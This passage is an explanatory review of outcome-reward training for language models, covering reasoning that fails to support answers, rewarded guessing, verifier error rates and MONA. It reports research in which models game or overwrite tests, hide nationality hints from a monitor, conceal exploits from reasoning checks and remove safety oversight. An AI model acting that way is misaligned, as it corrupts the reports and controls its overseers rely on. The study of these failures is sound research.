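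Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found the opposite in a model that answers questions about images. Outcome training raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they counted only the right answers that the written reasoning supported and didn't contradict, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of right answers that failed this test rose from about 3% to 12%, which accounts for almost the whole gain.

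They reduced the problem by having a judge rank the right answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning. If three answers are right, the best earns 1.5, the middle one 1 and the worst 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0. Poor reasoning therefore lowers the reward, but a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. With this reward, accuracy was 55.9%, or 54.7% without the flawed answers.

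In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If the probability hardly changed, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. They also checked whether a stronger model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could see the question.

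One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. In 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and in 17 the reasoning became less sufficient on its own to reach the answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked explanations before the outcome training raised both measures. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, without reducing accuracy.

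These studies measure different properties. Invalid reasoning can still agree with the answer, and the answer can still depend on it. But Wen and colleagues' theorem may explain why the results differ. If the model can find the answer without its written reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer equally often. Then $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, both expected advantages are 0, and training doesn't tend to keep the reasoning sound. Hard mathematics problems usually require written reasoning, so errors in it lead to wrong answers more often. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tests it directly.

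### Rewarded guessing

A guess can earn credit without any reasoning. Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, answering has an expected reward of $p$, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p > 0$.

GRPO has the same effect. If a group contains two right answers, three wrong answers and three admissions of ignorance, the wrong answers and the admissions all get an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly.

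A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs $t/(1-t)$, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the advantages in the same group become +1.11 for right answers, +0.52 for admissions of ignorance and −1.26 for wrong answers.

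In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank answer scores nothing. They argue that most widely used benchmarks score blanks the same way, so developers who compete on them have a reason to train models that guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each test's instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

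Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The reward's expected value is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model does best by stating its true confidence, $q = p$, and gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.63 if it states 90%. In the paper's experiments, this reward made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the number of right answers, whereas ordinary outcome training made confidence less accurate.

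Neither approach checks the reasoning. A model that has memorized an answer can be right and justifiably confident, even if its written derivation is nonsense.

### Where unsound steps matter

Unsound steps do little harm when the answer is all anyone needs and is easy to check. If a model factors 8,633 as 89 × 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, however the model found the factors. False starts that the model later corrects are also harmless, and penalizing them could discourage useful exploration.

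Wrong steps matter more on new problems. In the example with equal variables, a model that always takes the shortcut gets 95% of the training problems right. On a new set where the variables are equal at the maximum only half the time, it would get 50%, while a model that does the full derivation might still get 80%.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found signs that a model learns little from rewards for badly reasoned answers. Of the problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, initially solved less than 10% of the time, it learned to solve 26%, but another 30% stayed unlearned even though training had rewarded some right answers to them. The reasoning behind those answers was often incoherent or wrong, and the resulting updates had little in common with the updates from other problems. Ensuring that every group of eight answers contained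 one right answer didn't close the gap between the learned and unlearned problems. During longer training, the reward on some of the unlearned problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out problems fell. This is consistent with the model memorizing answers or finding narrow shortcuts, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

Unsound reasoning is also a problem when people rely on a model's explanations. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a medical model meant to give doctors transparent, step-by-step explanations. They trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions and acknowledge that it can reach right answers through incorrect reasoning. With four options, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. A doctor who reads a bad explanation of a correct diagnosis may apply the same reasoning to the next patient and reach a wrong diagnosis.

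For agents, a wrong step can do harm that a correct final result doesn't undo. Suppose an agent has to book one flight. It books two by mistake, then cancels one, which costs the customer a fee. A verifier that checks only whether the final record shows the right booking still gives the agent the full reward. If the reward doesn't include the fee, averaging over more episodes won't teach the agent to avoid it.

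## Scores that can be earned without doing the task

A verifier measures a proxy for what the designer wants, and sometimes an agent can satisfy the proxy without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Here the verifier rewards a wrong result, whereas the last section dealt with correct results reached through bad reasoning.

Suppose the reward in the key-and-door task comes from a sensor on the door, and a kick sets off the sensor even when the door stays shut. The agent takes the key half the time. At the door, it is equally likely to kick it or try to open it. A kick always earns 1, while trying to open the door earns 1 only with the key, so the starting value is 3/4. Without the key, kicking has an advantage of +1/2 and trying to open the door has an advantage of −1/2. With the key, both have an advantage of 0. Training therefore favours the kick. Once the agent always kicks,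 it earns 1 with or without the key, so taking the key also has an advantage of 0.

These advantages are exact. Better credit assignment can't fix the problem because every method takes the reward as given. It may also help the agent learn the exploit sooner. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant choices, exact hindsight credit could speed up learning to kick the door as much as it sped up learning the real task.

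*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect in a small grid world. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent learns to do it only if credit for the second box reaches that earlier step. The more future steps the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera.

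### Random errors, exploits and wrong generalization

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and classify the errors by what triggers them. A *random* error depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is correct, as when a checker loses one result in ten. A *systematic* error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic error that rewards wrong answers is *exploitable* if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

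An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the key is yellow in every training episode. An agent that has learned to fetch yellow objects will earn every reward by fetching the key, but will pick up a yellow cup when the next key is grey. Training with keys of different colours might help, but a better verifier wouldn't, because the rewards were already correct. Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking, which comes from a badly specified reward, from overfitting, which is a failure to generalize. They add that reward hacking can occur even when generalization is perfect.

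### How random errors shrink the signal

Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier gives. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r = 1)$$

A right answer has an expected reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong answer has one of $\rho^+$. The difference is

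$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the average reward is $\rho^+ + pJ$. Subtracting this as a baseline gives expected advantages of

$$\text{right: } (1-p)\,J \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -p\,J$$

Without errors, the advantages would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply both by $J$, which leaves their signs unchanged as long as $J$ is positive. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

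With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7. A lower $J$ weakens the signal in a pass/fail reward but hardly reduces the noise, so an equally precise update takes about $1/J^2$ times as many episodes, or about twice as many at $J = 0.7$ and 25 times as many at $J = 0.2$.

A developer who knows both error rates can replace the reward with $(\tilde r - \rho^+)/J$, whose expected value is $r$. The division magnifies the noise, so the correction restores the size of the signal but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. Gupta and Joshi report gains of roughly 1 to 7 points from noise corrections with real verifiers. Nobody has yet tested the corrections against an exploitable error.

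### The same error rate with a different effect

A verifier's average error rate can hide an exploit. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems, and the verifier accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Those errors could be random, or the verifier could be accepting every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which 5% of them happen to contain.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Advantage with random errors | Advantage with the exploitable phrase |
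|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1% | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 5% | −0.01 | +0.94 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 94% | −0.01 | −0.06 |

In both cases $J$ is 0.95, and about five in six rewarded answers are wrong. Random errors do little harm, because no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more often than any other and right answers still have by far the largest advantage. When the phrase causes the errors, wrong answers that contain it have the same advantage as right ones and are five times as common, so training reinforces them five times as often.

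The experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey follow this pattern:

| Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards flipped on 50% of questions | No learning |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% without errors |
| Any answer opening with "Certainly" passes | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
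| A language model judge accepts stock opening phrases | 94.3% of outputs become "Thought Process:" |
| The model can overwrite the program that evaluates it | It does so in 99.9% of attempts and solves 1.2% of problems |

In the experiments with planted keywords, the loss of accuracy depended on how much extra reward the keyword brought and how often the model used it before training. The model didn't learn to exploit a keyword that worked only half the time.

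The formula for $J$ gives only a rough estimate of how much harm random errors do. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4. In experiments on code, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

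Different verifiers make different errors. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. The language model's errors are also more dangerous if a policy can learn to trigger them.

Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

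### Leaky tests without a learned exploit

Researchers planted many of these errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied errors that already existed in a widely used set of programming tests. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey of credit assignment.) Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests each. A companion project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the problems, using GRPO for 400 steps. In one arm, programs earned a reward for passing the original tests, and in the other for passing the extra tests instead. The arms were otherwise the same, with five training runs each.

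About 15% of the rewarded attempts in the first arm were false positives by Zhang's definition, meaning they passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. (The paper elsewhere gives this share as 8.82%, but that figure fits the others only as a share of all attempts.) Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and found that 1,342, or 47.6%, were actually wrong. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct programs, used invalid inputs, required an unstated convention or hit a time limit. In two other model families, 45.4% and 62.8% of the false positives were actually wrong.

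The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. However, on 292 problems outside the training set, the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the other model, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Training had raised scores by only about two points, so the loss could be as much as roughly a third of that gain.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. False positives were as common in the first training steps as later on. The untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang also trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, although the test on one of them would probably have missed a rise of four points.

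The reward sometimes favoured wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. These programs may have failed to spread because each fitted the gaps in a single task's tests, whereas better programming helps on every task. This explanation is untested, and larger models or longer training could give a different result.

### Agents that learned to beat the tests

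Other models have learned to cheat on programming tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compare two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of task. One copy, whose grader didn't detect when the model modified the tests, was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training. The other, whose grader was stricter, almost never tried to cheat.

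Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the same tendency in four openly available models. They gave the models information about weaknesses in the testing software, either in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training, then trained them with GRPO on hard programming problems. All four came to pass this flawed evaluator much more often than a strict one that blocked the known exploits. When the prompt told the models not to use the exploits, they still learned them, but they did so later and used them less.

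Several differences could explain why these models learned to exploit the tests when Zhang's didn't. A method that disables the tests works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues' models also had information about the weaknesses in advance, and their problems were so hard that honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

Training can reinforce an exploit, like an honest success, only after the agent first produces it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the tests. Only two of eight models learned to do so without earlier training on examples of hacking.

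### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned reward hacking in the company's training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models and tools.

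In one experiment, four models trained on programming problems with exploitable tests. In the first version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the second, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. All four models learned to cheat in the first version, under most training settings. In the second, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

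Learning to cheat had an inconsistent effect on other behaviour. In the version with documents, the overall misconduct scores of the Olmo models that cheated ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which their rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Training on the documents had already raised the overall scores of two of the four models before they earned any reward for cheating. In a further experiment that combined documents and prompts, one model's score fell. These results suggest that learning to cheat can lead to wider misconduct, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and its earlier training.

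Wang and colleagues also found a limited effect. Both copies of the o3-mini model scored 0% on their main test for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. But the copy that had learned to cheat was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when doing so helped with its assigned goal.

One proposed mitigation is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to associate earning rewards with breaking rules. The UK group tried this too. Readers and respondents agreed in the comments on the post by Golechha, Black and Bloom that low misconduct rates and wide error bars made the results hard to interpret.

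In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Stronger tests and held-out checks

The obvious remedy is a better verifier. A stricter grader can help a lot when the model would otherwise learn an exploit, as the two o3-mini models show. In Zhang's experiment, the model didn't learn an exploit, and stronger tests removed the inflated reward but made little difference to its ability.

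Developers can find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, false positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on flagged tasks and 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of all false positives.

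Stronger tests can introduce errors. About half of Zhang's apparent false positives weren't clearly wrong programs, so a reward based on the extra tests would have penalized some correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software repair tasks in which 61.9% of the new tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Retraining a verifier against known exploits doesn't necessarily prevent new ones. In one experiment, retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that made the retrained verifiers accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

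A *held-out check* is a second verifier that measures performance but never supplies rewards. Hu and colleagues used their strict evaluator this way. If the training reward rises while the held-out score stays flat, the model may be exploiting the reward, as in the earlier case of a policy that scored well with one step scorer but not another. The check fails if both verifiers have the same weakness. It also stops being independent once developers train on it, because the policy can then learn to exploit it too. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that penalizing a model for revealing an exploit in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide the exploit instead of giving it up.

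### MONA: no credit from later results

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which changes how credit reaches earlier steps. It targets exploits that need at least two steps, such as blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes.

MONA leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts and adds an approval score, $r^A$, for how useful the action looks:

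$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a\Big(r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} r_k\Big]\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a\big(r(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\big)$$

The approval comes from an overseer, either a person or a model, who predicts whether the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must not wait to see how the episode turns out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

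In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing valid tests, and a second reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Suppose a program passes 60% of a thorough set of tests but all of an easy set:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
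|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training gives the easy tests more credit than the thorough ones because the program written later benefits from them. With MONA, the two sets get the same credit, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easy. If the overseer also valued thoroughness, the thorough set would get more credit.

Both methods used the same rewards, with ten training runs each. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and earned more reward, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. MONA earned less reward but produced better programs. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt the model to be a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

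In a second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

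A monitor penalized mentions of nationality in this experiment, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hidden hints. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, and the model still used hints. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval for the summary. The summaries again contained hidden hints, because their tone also influenced the frozen copy. Rollouts like those in VinePPO and Math-Shepherd are therefore unsuitable as a source of approval for MONA, however well they measure a step's effect on the final reward.

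The approval doesn't need to be very accurate. In the grid world, the agent still did the task when the researchers added noise to the approval scores, although with more noise it needed to count a few later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe a compromise in which the agent counts rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead. A longer horizon usually improves performance but gives the agent more opportunities for exploits.

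MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that lists the expected answers to its own tests. It could also try to mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Even without being misled, an overseer who judges individual steps can make the same mistakes as a process reward model. Longer steps leave room for more misconduct, so the designer has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate.

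MONA reduces performance most when the best strategy looks wrong at first. In its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, and training with MONA would not have credited it for the eventual win. In Go the reward is exactly right, so preventing the program from learning such moves would have had no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first. They intend it for more capable systems whose rewards may be wrong in ways that people can't detect.
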